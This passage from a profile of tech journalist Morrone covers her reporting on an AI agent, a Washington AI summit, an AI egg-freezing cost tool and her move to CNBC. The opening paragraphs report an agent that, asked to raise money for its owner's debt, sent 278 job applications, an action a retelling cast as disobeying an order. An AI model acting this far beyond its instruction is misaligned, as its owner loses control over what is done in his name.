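Morrone also exchanged messages with the agent. When asked about its existence, it wrote that it had something that felt like experience but could not tell whether this was consciousness. She called the reply a "familiar simulation of self-reflection". She then quoted at length its complaint that Anthropic, which made its underlying model, Opus 4.6, had trained it on writing taken without permission, and wrote that it had "tattled" on its makers. But the agent had also said that it did not know what it was trained on, and a model can produce such a complaint from the many articles about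 AI and copyright, so the complaint is very weak evidence about Anthropic. The story includes no response from the company.

The account of the job search is more useful. Morrone concluded that the more freedom people give agents, the harder it becomes to settle who is responsible for what they do. Botero supplied the money, the debt and the first instruction, and he could still say no. Axios left out the debt when it retold the story on 9 March in a list of alarming AI behaviour, so the agent appeared to ignore an order. In the full version, the search was a plausible, if excessive, way of raising the money Botero had asked for. Morrone did not explain who had counted the 278 applications.

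### The Washington summit and egg freezing

Axios held its annual AI conference in Washington on 25 March 2026. Morrone's report, *AI optimism collides with public fear*, appeared the next day and is based on what the speakers said on stage. Dina Powell McCormick, the president of Meta, called AI a "transformation of humanity" and a mostly affordable equaliser. She wanted rival companies to agree on some shared values about safety.

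The politicians were more worried. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, cited data showing that AI was less popular with Americans than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. He warned that voters on the left and right would come after the industry with "pitchforks" if its leaders showed no empathy. But he called a proposed halt to new data centres "idiocy". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, talked about harm to children and to the places where companies build data centres. He expected voters to punish lawmakers who let the companies do as they liked.

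Morrone was most critical of Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser. Kratsios said the administration could support AI and still respond to people's fears. Morrone wrote that when pressed on jobs, child safety and rising costs, he kept returning to President Trump's promise to protect consumers from higher energy bills and offered nothing new on safeguards.

She presented the day as a clash between a confident Silicon Valley and an anxious Washington. Her quotations show a less clear divide, since Kratsios was about as optimistic as Meta, and Warner opposed the halt that some critics of the industry wanted. She gave no figures of her own for public opinion and did not identify the data Warner mentioned.

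A week later, on 2 April, she wrote about a much narrower use of AI. Sunfish, a company that helps people plan and pay for fertility treatment, was launching an egg-freezing programme. Its software analyses a patient's biological data to predict how many mature eggs she will store, and uses that to estimate the cost of reaching her target. If she falls short, Sunfish pays for a second round of treatment. Axios' *AI meets egg freezing* (2026) focused mainly on the cost. Fertility treatment puts many American families into debt, and patients, unlike people taking out a mortgage, seldom know the final bill in advance.

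This is predictive AI, which estimates a number from past data, rather than generative AI, which produces text or images. The offer of a free second round gives Sunfish a reason not to set its estimates too high. The offer covers only the number of eggs, which does not guarantee a pregnancy. Morrone's Axios staff page listed this story and the one on the summit as her featured work.

### The move to CNBC

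*Axios hires Olson as ME for AI and technology coverage* (Roush, 2026) reports that on 28 August 2026 Axios announced Bradley Olson of The Wall Street Journal as its new managing editor for AI and technology. Twelve days later, AI+ published a farewell to Morrone. Neither announcement connects the two moves.

She edited the farewell issue of 9 September herself. It led with Muse, an agent from Meta that works through its own web browser and has a free version for the public. Another item covered OpenAI's announcement of a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time, and a mathematician's question about whether it had drawn on his unpublished work. In a third, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. At the bottom, under "+ This", her colleagues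 linked to a clip of her first appearance on The Screen Savers.

CNBC, the US business news channel, hired her as technology editor in San Francisco, reporting to Christina Passariello. Her start date was 28 September, and this is her latest known post as of December 2026. She returned to a cable television company, this time as an editor, 23 years after leaving TechTV.
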